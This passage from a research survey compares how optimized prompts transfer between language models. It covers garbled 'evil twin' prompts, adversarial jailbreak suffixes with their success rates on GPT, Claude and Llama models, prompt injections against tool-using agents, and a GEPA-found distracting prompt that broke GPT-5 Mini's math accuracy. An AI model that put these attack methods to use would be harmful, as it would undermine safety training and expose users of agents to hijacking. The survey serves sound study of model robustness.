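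The prompts depend on something models learn. When Kervadec and colleagues ran AutoPrompt on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b, accuracy was 0% in nearly all cases. On the trained model, machine-made prompts reached 46.1% accuracy and human ones 28.8%, but the two kinds activated largely different units. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. In the smaller OPT-350m, many of the units typical of AutoPrompt's prompts responded to programming terms. Kervadec and colleagues could not explain why such units help a model name the right continent.

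### Copying the effect of a readable prompt

All the searches so far try to raise a task score. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, instead searched for an unreadable prompt that has the same effect as a readable one. Write P(d | p) for the probability that the model writes response d after prompt p, and let p* be the readable prompt. The quantity to minimize is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

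D(p* ‖ p) = average over responses d to p* of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

It is zero if the two prompts give every response the same probability. The researchers estimated it by having the model write 100 responses to p*. The first term does not depend on p, so the search only has to minimize

−Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | p)

The program searches for the prompt that makes the model most likely to write those same 100 responses. It is a gradient-guided token search originally built to find adversarial suffixes.

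One of the readable prompts was "Name two ways to aerate soil." Given the responses and asked what prompt could have produced them, GPT-4 suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 from the original. The search on Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a divergence of 3.7. The garbled prompt reproduced the original's effect much more closely, perhaps because GPT-4's prompt doesn't ask for exactly two ways.

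To test transfer, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts optimized on Vicuna-7B to other models. GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original, readable prompt on a scale from 1 to 3.

| Receiving model | Rated 3 (answers faithfully) | Rated 2 | Rated 1 (does not answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| Mistral Small | 67 | 12 | 21 |
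| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

These counts are high for text that looks like noise. Gemini Pro got more top ratings than the source model, though it also failed outright more often. But the counts don't show that gains transferred, because there are no ratings for the readable originals or for GPT-4's paraphrases on the same models. The rating is also a much looser test than the divergence, since a response can answer the question about soil well without resembling what Vicuna would have written.

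A bigger problem is that these 100 searches started from GPT-4's readable guesses and then changed tokens, and many of the original words survived. The example above still contains "aerate soil", and a person could work out the topic. One optimized prompt, about the meaning of a line on waves and the hand of God, is almost unchanged from GPT-4's sentence and has the same divergence. A capable model may answer such prompts as it would a message full of typing errors, by inferring the intended meaning.

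The starting point of the search matters. Searches that started from GPT-4's guess came closer to the original prompt than the guess itself 92% of the time, while searches that started from arbitrary tokens did so about half the time. Even the arbitrary starts sometimes led to related words in languages other than English. For a question about when atomic weapons were first used, the result contained the Spanish word for "when", a form of "nuclear" and the beginning of the Russian word for "use". This looks like gibberish to an English reader, but a model trained on several languages has probably learned what each piece means.

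The surviving words do not fully explain why these prompts work. When Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown word, the model's responses generally changed more for the optimized prompts than for the readable ones. If the odd tokens were only noise, replacing most of them would have changed little. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, likewise found that gibberish prompts for producing specific texts, including harmless news headlines, mostly stopped working when a single token was removed.

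Both experiments tested the strings on the models that had produced them. The odd tokens may fine-tune the effect on the source model, while the recognizable words may produce most of the effect on Gemini or GPT-4. Repeating the replacement test on the receiving models would help settle this.

### Transfer between small and large models

Melamed and colleagues also ran searches on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. These searches started from arbitrary tokens, so readable starting prompts cannot explain the result. The table gives the average divergence from the original prompt's effect for three of the seven sizes. A lower number means a closer match.

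| Prompt optimized on | On 70 million weights | On 1 billion | On 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 13.3 | 26.8 | 28.5 |
| 1 billion | 17.0 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 18.0 | 22.7 | 19.7 |

The paper concludes that prompts transfer poorly from small models to large ones and very well in the other direction. It divides each divergence by the divergence on the source model, so it compares values within each row. By this measure, the largest model's prompts appear to transfer very well, since their divergence is lower on the smallest model (18.0) than on the largest model itself (19.7).

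But the smallest model has low divergence with any of these prompts, and its own prompts give 13.3. Each column compares prompts from other models with the receiving model's own. By this comparison, moving prompts from the largest model to the smallest raises the divergence by 35%, and moving them from the smallest to the largest raises it by 44%. Transfer to the larger model is still worse, but the asymmetry is much smaller.

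The same choice explains an apparent conflict with RLPrompt. Deng and colleagues concluded that prompts move well from small models to large ones and badly from large to small. On film reviews, prompts learned on GPT-2 large fell from 88.1% on that model to 65.5% on DistilGPT-2, while prompts learned on DistilGPT-2 rose from 72.2% to 75.4% on GPT-2 large. Much of this difference arises because the large model is better at the task. DistilGPT-2 scored 6.7 points lower with the large model's prompts than with its own, and the large model scored 12.7 points lower with DistilGPT-2's prompts than with its own. By this measure, moving prompts from small to large was worse in this pair too.

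### Scrambled text that many models can decode

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, built portability into the search. Their title alludes to the 2019 paper on image classifiers, and they make a similar claim about text, that unreadable strings contain patterns many models can use. For an ordinary sentence S, they look for the string x that maximizes

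Σ over models M, Σ over tasks t of log P_M(S | x, t)

Here t is an instruction, such as to translate the string back into natural language. The best string is the one from which several models can most easily recover the original sentence, S. The search starts with the words of S in random order, mixed with exclamation marks. At each step, the program uses the gradients of Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B separately to generate candidate strings, each with a single token changed. It converts the candidates back into text, because the two models tokenize text differently, and keeps the one with the best total score across both models.

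The researchers then asked readable questions about the scrambled text. One set of 100 texts contained facts about invented companies and people, so a model could not answer from memory. The researchers also used 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems because they worried that models might answer the first kind of question by picking out a keyword. The five models given these questions were two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

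| Text given | Invented facts, source models | Invented facts, receiving models | Arithmetic, source models | Arithmetic, receiving models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 93% | 98% | 74% | 88% |
| Shuffled words (start of the search) | 48% | 54% | 16% | 27% |
| Optimized string | 90% | 80% | 31% | 54% |

The optimized strings raise accuracy on the receiving models by about 27 points over the shuffled words in both sets, even though the search used neither these models nor these questions. But the strings are worse than the ordinary sentence everywhere, and much worse for arithmetic. These results show that models can get information from unreadable text, but not that unreadable text works better than readable text.

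Duan and colleagues also trained models on such strings. Training changes a model's weights, so this is not input optimization, but it tests whether a new model can learn anything from the strings. They took 1,000 pairs of instructions and good answers, shortened the instructions, and replaced them with scrambled versions while leaving the answers readable. They trained three base models on the scrambled pairs and, for comparison, on the readable ones. GPT-4o compared the responses to new, ordinary requests. The models trained on scrambled instructions won 49.8% of comparisons for Llama-3-8B, 47.1% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2% for Llama-3-70B, where 50% would be a tie.

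This evidence is weaker than it sounds because models can learn a lot from the readable answers alone. On MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training with either scrambled or readable instructions and 58.2% after training with no instructions. The scrambled instructions made a clearer difference for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with them, 76.0% with readable ones, and about 63% with random tokens or no instructions.

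The test is also weaker than the shifted-label experiment on pictures, where the visible content taught the wrong answers. The scrambled instructions still contain readable words that point to the right answer, so good results don't show how much a model learns from the strange tokens and how much from the familiar ones.

Duan and colleagues removed each token in turn and measured how far Llama-3-8B's final internal vector moved. Removing tokens that also appear in the original sentence usually moved it more than removing the others, which suggests that these familiar tokens matter most. As the model read the question, its internal representation of the scrambled text also moved closer to that of the original sentence, especially at the words related to the text. The researchers conclude that models filter out the noise, pick out the relevant words and use the context to infer how those words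 belong together.

This need not contradict the replacement test on the evil twins, which found that tokens in garbled prompts mattered more on the whole than tokens in readable ones. Duan and colleagues compared tokens within a scrambled string, where the strange tokens can have some effect while the surviving words have a larger one.

Duan and colleagues tested whether keywords alone were enough by keeping only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens in each arithmetic problem. Llama-3-8B got at most 12% right with these, compared with 50% for the optimized strings. The comparison is not quite fair, because in the paper's printed example, about a seastar with 14 arms, even the 70% version omits the number 14 and so can't be solved, while the optimized string keeps every number. Results were much worse when the search was barred from using any of the original words.

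*Spurious Prompts*, a 2026 paper on whether irrelevant prompts can steer language models, tries to limit this kind of leftover meaning. Its instructions for generating new prompts require 65% to 80% of the tokens to be pure gibberish and forbid phrases that coach the model toward correct answers. But they also require each prompt to tell the assistant to answer the user's question directly, so part of every prompt has an ordinary meaning.

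## Adversarial suffixes: how far they carry over to other models

Melamed and colleagues borrowed their token search from work on adversarial suffixes, which get a chat model to comply with harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The score is the share of harmful requests that the model complies with (the success rate), so a native gain here is a failure of the model's safety training. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether these gains transfer, although the second reproduced part of the first's results.

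### The claim of transfer in 2023

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapts AutoPrompt to find adversarial suffixes. The program keeps the token swaps that make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing to the request. It searches for one suffix that works on 25 requests at once, and it can add up the scores from several source models so that the suffix depends less on any one of them.

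When a suffix was optimized on a single model and tested on new requests to the same model, it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 84% of the time on Llama 2 7B. To test transfer to other models, the team optimized two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on both Vicunas and two sizes of Guanaco, another family of small open chat models. They made a fourth by joining suffixes. The table shows the success rates on 388 requests not used in the search.

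| Receiving model | Request alone | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of the four works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues called the suffixes "highly transferable". Their headline rates, like those in the last column, count a request as a success if any of the four suffixes works. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures than its table, 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.) The gains from a single suffix are smaller. The third suffix raised the success rate by about 46 points on GPT-3.5, 21 on GPT-4 and less than 2 on Claude 2. The gains on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are still large for models whose weights the team never saw.

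The choice of source models affected transfer a good deal, and the effect varied by target model. The suffix optimized on both Vicuna and Guanaco worked far better on Claude 1 than the suffixes optimized on Vicuna alone, but somewhat worse on GPT-4.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the success rate on GPT-3.5 was high because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copy. They also mentioned the explanation from the 2019 image debate, that many models learn the same non-robust features. Some suffixes contained readable fragments that roughly expressed the search's goal, such as an instruction about how to begin the answer. Any model that follows instructions could respond to such a fragment, so part of the transfer may not depend on the strange tokens.

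The team also saw overfitting to the source models. As they optimized the third suffix, its success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the fit to the source models did not get worse.

### Thirteen open models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the same search on 13 open models from eight families. Developers had trained six of these (two each from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families) for safety by preference optimization, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. The other seven, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had not received this training.

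Meade and colleagues optimized three suffixes independently on each of the three sets of source models that had worked best in the earlier paper: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They measured the transferred gain, which is the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, but set negative values to zero, so their results cannot show whether a suffix made a model refuse more often. They tested on the same 25 requests that the search had used, which should make success easier than on new requests.

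The mean change was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama 2 7B and Starling-7B-β, which implies that no suffix helped on these models, since no value could be negative. Transfer was also poor on the other three preference-trained models. It was uneven on the remaining models. Suffixes from two of the three source sets had some effect on MPT-7B, and the Vicuna suffixes had some effect on Guanaco-7B, but OpenChat-3.5 resisted the suffixes even though it had no preference training for safety.

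The researchers also optimized suffixes on the six preference-trained models, singly and in pairs from the same family, in case Vicuna was too easy a model to learn from. These suffixes did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B and vice versa, although the two models differ mainly in size. The search often failed even on the model used for the optimization. Three suffixes optimized on Llama 2 13B raised the attack's success rate on that model by an average of only 4 points, and two of the three had no effect on any of the 25 requests.

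Meade and colleagues also tested two commercial models. The suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5, as in the earlier paper, but had little effect on GPT-4. The researchers drew no firm conclusion from this because OpenAI might have patched its models against such strings since 2023, and outsiders cannot see which filters it runs.

### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

The papers disagree more about what counts as transfer than about the data. Zou and colleagues showed that a search can find suffixes that work on several models it did not use. Meade and colleagues asked whether a typical suffix works on most other models, and they explicitly do not rule out suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models.

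The choice of receiving models explains part of the difference. GPT-3.5, where the original transfer rates were highest, had supplied training data for the main source model. Transfer to Claude 2 was already low in 2023. Adding six preference-trained open models made resistant models a much larger share of those tested.

Meade and colleagues also changed the scorer. According to them, the earlier work counted an answer as a success if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. They instead used Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful content. In one of their examples, Starling-7B-β was asked how to steal from a shop, agreed to help, and then gave advice on how to avoid stealing. An answer like this is harmless but would probably pass the phrase test. Llama-Guard is closer to an independent check because the search rewards only an agreeable beginning to the answer. However,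 Llama-Guard doesn't measure whether a harmful answer is accurate or useful.

The number of runs matters most for the native rates. Meade and colleagues repeated the single-model experiment three times with the phrase-matching scorer, on 100 new requests:

| Model (source and receiver) | Zou and colleagues | Replication, best of three | Replication, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 98.0% | 93.3% | 75.8% ± 20.8 |
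| Llama 2 7B | 84.0% | 59.7% | 38.0% ± 19.8 |

For Vicuna, the best run comes close to the original figure, but the average is more than 20 points lower. For Llama 2, even the best run is well below the original figure, a gap the researchers attribute to the random choice of the 25 requests. With this much variation, the same method can look quite different depending on whether a paper reports the best suffix or the mean.

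Counting any success among several tries raises the rate further, and it does so even without a suffix. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent plain harmful requests to six models with different numbers of tries. GPT-3.5 complied at least once with 46% of the requests in 5 tries, 56% in 15 tries and 67% in 80. For Vicuna the figures were 58%, 83% and 98%. The last column of the 2023 table gives the suffixes four chances and the plain request one, so it overstates the gain by some unknown amount. (The GPT models in that test gave the same answer every time, so a fair comparison would have needed four wordings of the plain request.)

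### Measurements on newer models

Luo and Han tested 100 harmful requests with and without suffixes from the 2023 method, allowing 15 tries either way. With the suffixes, the success rate rose from 56% to 99% on GPT-3.5, from 22% to 40% on Llama 3 and from 7% to 15% on GPT-4o. On Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 5% to 2%, a difference of three requests that could easily be chance. Vicuna had the highest rate with the suffixes, 100%, but the gain was only 17 points because the plain requests already succeeded 83% of the time.

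Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer to newer models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a message. The researchers optimized strings to go both before and after the hidden instruction, not just suffixes. The scoring is stricter than in the earlier studies because a program checks whether the agent carried out the unwanted action.

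The team searched for strings using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fitting them either to a single task or to many tasks at once. It then tried the strings unchanged on seven other models.

| Model | Strings fitted to one task | Strings fitted to many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
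| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The strings still succeeded about 24% to 36% of the time on the two larger ordinary Qwen models, and slightly less often on the version that reasons at length before it answers. They almost always failed on models outside the Qwen family, though Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception. This fits the finding in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) that attacks transfer more often between models with similar internal representations.

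These are raw success rates, so they may include attacks that would have worked without the optimized strings. On Qwen3-4B, a plain hidden instruction without the strings succeeded in about 25% of the tasks in one of the four task areas, 20% in another, and almost never in the other two. If the larger Qwen models behave similarly, the strings account for only part of their 22% to 36% success rates. For models that carried out the instruction less than 2% of the time with the strings, the strings can't have added more than 2 percentage points.

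Hofer and colleagues also included only cases in which the strings had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B, the source model. This is reasonable for a transfer test, but it inflates the source model's success rate, which was only 23% to 24% over the full set of tasks. Part of the drop between Qwen3-4B and the larger related models may therefore be because some strings worked on Qwen3-4B by chance.

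The study used a single source model and notes that strings found by searching on several might transfer better. The result may also be specific to this kind of search. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that strings written by a model trained with reinforcement learning carried over to other model families.

### Three explanations of failed transfer

When a suffix fails on a new model, it may fit the source model and nothing else. Alternatively, the receiving model may resist all suffixes of this kind, or a filter that the provider has placed around the model may stop the request or the answer. Only the first of these is a fact about the suffix. The explanations predict different results in further tests:

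| Explanation | Suffixes optimized on the receiving model | Suffixes from other source models | Same model without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suffix fits its source model | Work | Some may work | No change |
| The receiving model resists such suffixes | Fail | Fail | No change |
| A filter blocks them | Mostly fail | Mostly fail | Work |

In a transfer grid, a resistant model has low values throughout its column, including on the diagonal. A suffix that works only on the model it was optimized against has a high value on the diagonal and low values in the rest of its row.

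By this test, transfer to the two Llama 2 models seems to have failed for partly different reasons. Suffixes optimized on Llama 2 7B worked on 38% of new requests on average, while those optimized on Vicuna had no effect on it, so a poor fit is at least part of the explanation. However, the two results come from different scorers, and when Llama-Guard did the scoring, the gain from suffixes optimized on the 7B model itself was low and varied widely. Llama 2 13B hardly responded even to suffixes optimized on it, which suggests that it is resistant.

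A failed search is weak evidence of resistance, however, because another search may succeed. Luo and Han tested several published methods that produce strings on one model for use on others. With one method, Llama 2 complied with 97% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4 with 2%. With another, the rates were 2% and 44%. Neither model was more resistant to both methods, and the near-zero result for Claude Sonnet 4 with the 2023 method does not show that it resists optimized strings in general.

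Varying the receiving model's training gives better evidence that resistance belongs to that model. Meade and colleagues took the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, and used examples to teach copies of it to refuse. One copy learned from the answers of the preference-trained Llama 2 7B. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of requests without a suffix over five test sets, but suffixes optimized on it succeeded within the first few steps of the search. The two models had the same architecture and starting weights, so the preference-trained model's greater resistance must come from its later training, although the experiment does not show which part of that training matters.

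*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger sample, with 10,000 suffixes for each of four small open models. Suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. When the researchers tried each model's own suffixes on requests other than the ones they were made for, the suffixes worked less often on Llama than on Qwen, which was the most susceptible of the four. Success rates on Llama were low whichever model the suffixes came from, which suggests that much of the asymmetry is due to the model being attacked.

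Ball and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model, the difference between its average internal vector for harmful requests and its average for harmless ones. In all four models, suffixes that moved a request's vector further away from refusal were more likely to work on new requests. The same was true of Llama's suffixes on Qwen, but Qwen's suffixes had too few successes on Llama to tell. This measurement could help separate the first two explanations. A suffix from another model is a poor fit if it barely moves the vector while the model's own suffixes move it a long way, whereas the model is resistant if no suffix moves it much. The measurement requires access to the weights, so outsiders cannot make it on GPT-5 or Claude.

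*Snare* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse these two explanations. It reports almost no transfer in either direction between a model and a lightly modified copy, but this does not establish that suffixes fit one exact set of weights. The modification was a defense designed to make the search fail, and suffixes optimized on the modified copy did not work even there. Suffixes from the original model may therefore have failed because the copy was resistant, and those from the copy may have failed because they had no effect to transfer.

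The closest test of an attack made specifically for GPT-5 uses a language model to write readable injections and revise them after seeing GPT-5's responses. Hofer and colleagues found that this attack succeeded in about 5% of attempts on GPT-5, compared with about 45% on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 often asked a clarifying question instead of acting. Since GPT-5 resists even attacks made for it, the strings optimized on Qwen probably don't fail there mainly because they were made for a different model. The paper also cites a public competition in which 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen all failed on closed models. But GPT-5's resistance is far from complete, since a many-task version of the readable attack succeeded in at least one of four attempts on 30% of the task pairs.

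Ideally, one would detect a filter by running the same model with and without it. This is simple with open models, since anyone can run the weights alone, which is one reason Meade and colleagues relied on them. For commercial models, the evidence is mostly indirect. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website often returned no answer at all, which suggested a filter in front of the model, and that the programming interface did not seem to have this filter. An empty or instant reply suggests a filter, whereas a refusal that discusses the request probably comes from the model. Chen and colleagues reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a service that adds its own filter, and they think this probably explains the low attack success rate on that model.

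Filters can also vary between customers and over time. Luo and Han warn that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts that have repeatedly broken the rules, so two teams could measure different success rates on the same model. Zou and colleagues told the companies about their results before publishing and expected their printed examples to stop working. If one of those suffixes fails on a commercial model today, the provider may have blocked that string, so the failure would be weak evidence about how well the suffix originally transferred.

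## GEPA: readable prompts improved by a language model

Prompts written by a language model are usually readable, so a person can guess which parts should help other models. GEPA, an optimizer from 2025, produced such prompts, and they kept most of their gain when used on another company's model. Similar optimizers have had much weaker results in tests.

### Earlier optimizers and the 2023 transfer test

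APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), from 2022, shows a language model some inputs with their correct outputs and asks what the instruction was. It collects many answers, tries each one as a prompt and keeps the best. APE found a longer version of "Let's think step by step", a common prompt for arithmetic problems. The new prompt begins "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and adds a phrase about being sure of the answer. On OpenAI's text-davinci-002, it beat the common prompt by 3.3 points on MultiArith and 2.3 on GSM8K, two sets of school arithmetic problems. In *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023) reran both prompts on its successor, text-davinci-003, and the differences shrank to 1.0 and 0.6 points. They took this as a sign that the newer model was less sensitive to paraphrasing.

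OPRO (optimization by prompting), from 2023, gives the proposing model a list of earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. For Google's PaLM 2-L, it found the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." Another 2023 method, APO, has the model criticize the mistakes a prompt led to, then revise the prompt. PE2, from Ye and colleagues, gives the proposing model more detailed directions for this.

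Ye and colleagues tested whether optimized prompts transfer by running five GSM8K prompts on four other models. One was the common prompt, two had been optimized by APO and PE2 on text-davinci-003, and two had been optimized by OPRO on PaLM 2-L. The optimized prompts generally beat the common one on Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, two small open models, but the common prompt beat all the optimized ones on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They concluded that optimized prompts do not reliably transfer to other models.

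Ye and colleagues suspect that "Let's think step by step" appears in public collections of training data, so some models may have learned to respond to that exact phrase. If so, the optimized prompts lost on GPT-3.5 partly because the baseline suited that model unusually well, and the loss is weak evidence of how closely the prompts were fitted to their source models. They also limited prompts to 50 or 200 tokens, and note that longer ones might transfer better.

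A readable prompt can also exploit a weakness of the model it was optimized on. In one experiment, PE2 was given sums in base 8, such as 5 + 6 = 13, without any mention of the base. It wrote a prompt that told the model to add the numbers normally, then add 2 if both numbers were below 50 and 22 otherwise. The rule is wrong, but the prompt scored 37%, whereas one that correctly named base 8 scored only 28% even after optimization. A model good at base-8 addition would presumably do better with the correct instruction, so the gain probably depends on the source model being bad at it.

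### How GEPA works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines written feedback with an evolutionary search. Earlier methods also used evolution. Promptbreeder, for example, evolves both a population of prompts and the instructions for mutating them, according to *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper on a coding assistant.

Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA for systems that call a model several times, with a separate prompt for each step. Their system for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, searches with the original question and summarizes what it finds. It then writes a second search query, summarizes the new results and answers. The optimizer had 150 training questions and 300 validation questions. It works as follows:

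1. Score the starting prompts on every validation question and put them in a pool.
2. Choose a parent from the pool and one of its steps to revise, taking the steps in turn.
3. Run the parent on three training questions. Record the inputs, the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores and any written feedback. For HotpotQA, the feedback lists the relevant documents that the system has not yet found.
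4. Give a language model this record and the current prompt, and have it write a new prompt for that step.
5. Run the revised system on the same three questions, and discard the revision if the average score has not risen.
6. Score a successful revision on all the validation questions and add it to the pool.
7. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best validation average.

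Three questions are a noisy test, so some revisions will pass by luck. Testing on the validation set limits the harm from these revisions, and it uses most of the budget.

GEPA does not always revise the candidate with the best average. For each validation question, it looks up which candidates got the highest score, and only those can become parents. Suppose the pool contains three candidates and there are four questions:

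| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong |
| B | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

GEPA drops B because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. A has or ties for the top score on three questions and C does on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. An optimizer that always revised the best candidate would never revise C, although only C can answer question 4.

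On four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points with its rule for choosing which candidate to revise. The gain fell to 6.1 points when Agrawal and colleagues changed the rule to always revise the best candidate, and to 5.1 when they kept the best four.

In step 4, the revising model is instructed to include all the "niche and domain specific factual information" it can find in the record, as well as any strategy that might generalize. This is one reason to expect GEPA's prompts to contain facts about the task that would be useful to any model.

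### The multi-hop search prompt

The starting prompt for the step that writes the second search query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It doesn't indicate that a search has already taken place. Agrawal and colleagues print the much longer prompt that GEPA produced for this step on GPT-4.1 Mini. The table sorts that prompt's main points by whether they describe the task or could mainly suit one model. This classification is a judgment from reading the prompt, and no experiment has tested it.

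| What the optimized prompt contains | Probable type |
|---|---|
| The first search used the original question | Task knowledge: a fact about the system |
| The missing documents are often about a broader or related subject that the summary mentions and the question does not | Task knowledge: a pattern in the questions |
| If the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, search for the region | Task knowledge, but probably copied from a training question |
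| Write a concise question or keyword phrase | Task knowledge: suits the search tool, which stays the same |
| Do not paraphrase the question or repeat known facts | Possibly model-specific: corrects a habit |
| Ask which subject the summary hints at but the first search missed | Possibly model-specific: some models may do this unprompted |

The prompt that GEPA found for the same step on Qwen3-8B helps to check this. It also directs the model toward documents that the first search missed, and it also warns against duplicating the original question. The warning therefore probably corrects a habit that both models have. Two separate searches on models from different companies arrived at much the same advice, which is good evidence that most of it concerns the task. (They received the same kind of feedback, though, and a list of missing documents naturally leads to advice about finding missing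 documents.)

The Qwen3-8B prompt also has some clutter. It gives the clothing brand Carhartt and the singer Aubrey O'Day as examples of names to search for, presumably because they came up in training questions. Deleting one sentence at a time and rescoring both models would show which sentences affect each model's score.

The same loop can find harmful prompts. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score and had GEPA look for distracting additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition math problems. It produced a prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Nothing in the prompt would look like an attack to a person reading it, but it cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its responses with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

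### Transfer from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini

Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts for six benchmarks using only Qwen3-8B, then used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The benchmarks were HotpotQA, AIME-2025, LiveBench-Math, IFBench (following precise instructions about the form of an answer), HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim) and PUPA (getting help from an outside model without revealing private details). For comparison, they optimized prompts directly on GPT-4.1 Mini with GEPA and with MIPROv2, an earlier optimizer that searches over instructions and worked examples together. The table shows the gains over the starting prompts, in points.

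| Benchmark | Native gain on Qwen3-8B | Same prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini | GEPA run on GPT-4.1 Mini | MIPROv2 run on GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 20.00 | 27.67 | 31.00 | 20.00 |
| IFBench | 1.71 | 2.04 | 4.93 | 1.36 |
| HoVer | 17.00 | 8.34 | 5.34 | 2.00 |
| PUPA | 11.03 | 11.48 | 15.90 | 4.80 |
| AIME-2025 | 4.67 | 3.34 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 3.25 | 1.11 | 5.93 | 3.64 |
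| Average of six | 9.62 | 9.00 | 12.19 | 5.64 |
| Average without HotpotQA | 7.53 | 5.26 | 8.42 | 2.76 |

The prompts GEPA optimized on Qwen3-8B gained 9.00 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, nearly as much as the 9.62 points they gained on Qwen3-8B. MIPROv2 gained only 5.64 points, even though it optimized its prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, but GEPA may simply be the better optimizer. Comparing two sets of GEPA prompts shows the effect of transfer more clearly. Those optimized directly on GPT-4.1 Mini gained 12.19 points there, so the prompts from Qwen3-8B provided about three quarters of that gain.

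More than half of the 9.00 points comes from HotpotQA, and without it the average falls to 5.26. MIPROv2 gets a similar boost from HotpotQA, so the transferred prompts still lead it when that benchmark is excluded. But Agrawal and colleagues also optimized prompts directly on GPT-4.1 Mini with a version of MIPROv2 that changes only the instructions. This version gained nothing on HotpotQA but averaged 4.93 points on the other five benchmarks, almost as much as the transferred prompts.

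The HotpotQA gain, 83 more correct answers out of 300, is far too large to be chance. Some of it may come from answer format, because GEPA's Qwen3-8B prompt for the answering step requires very short answers. The smallest gains could be due to chance. On IFBench, 2.04 points are equivalent to six of the 294 test items. On AIME, where the model tried each of the 30 problems five times, 3.34 points are five more correct answers out of 150. The gain on LiveBench-Math is one or two problems out of about 120.

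The experiment tested transfer only from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 Mini, so it does not show whether prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini would help Qwen3-8B.

### A science-reasoning study with very few questions

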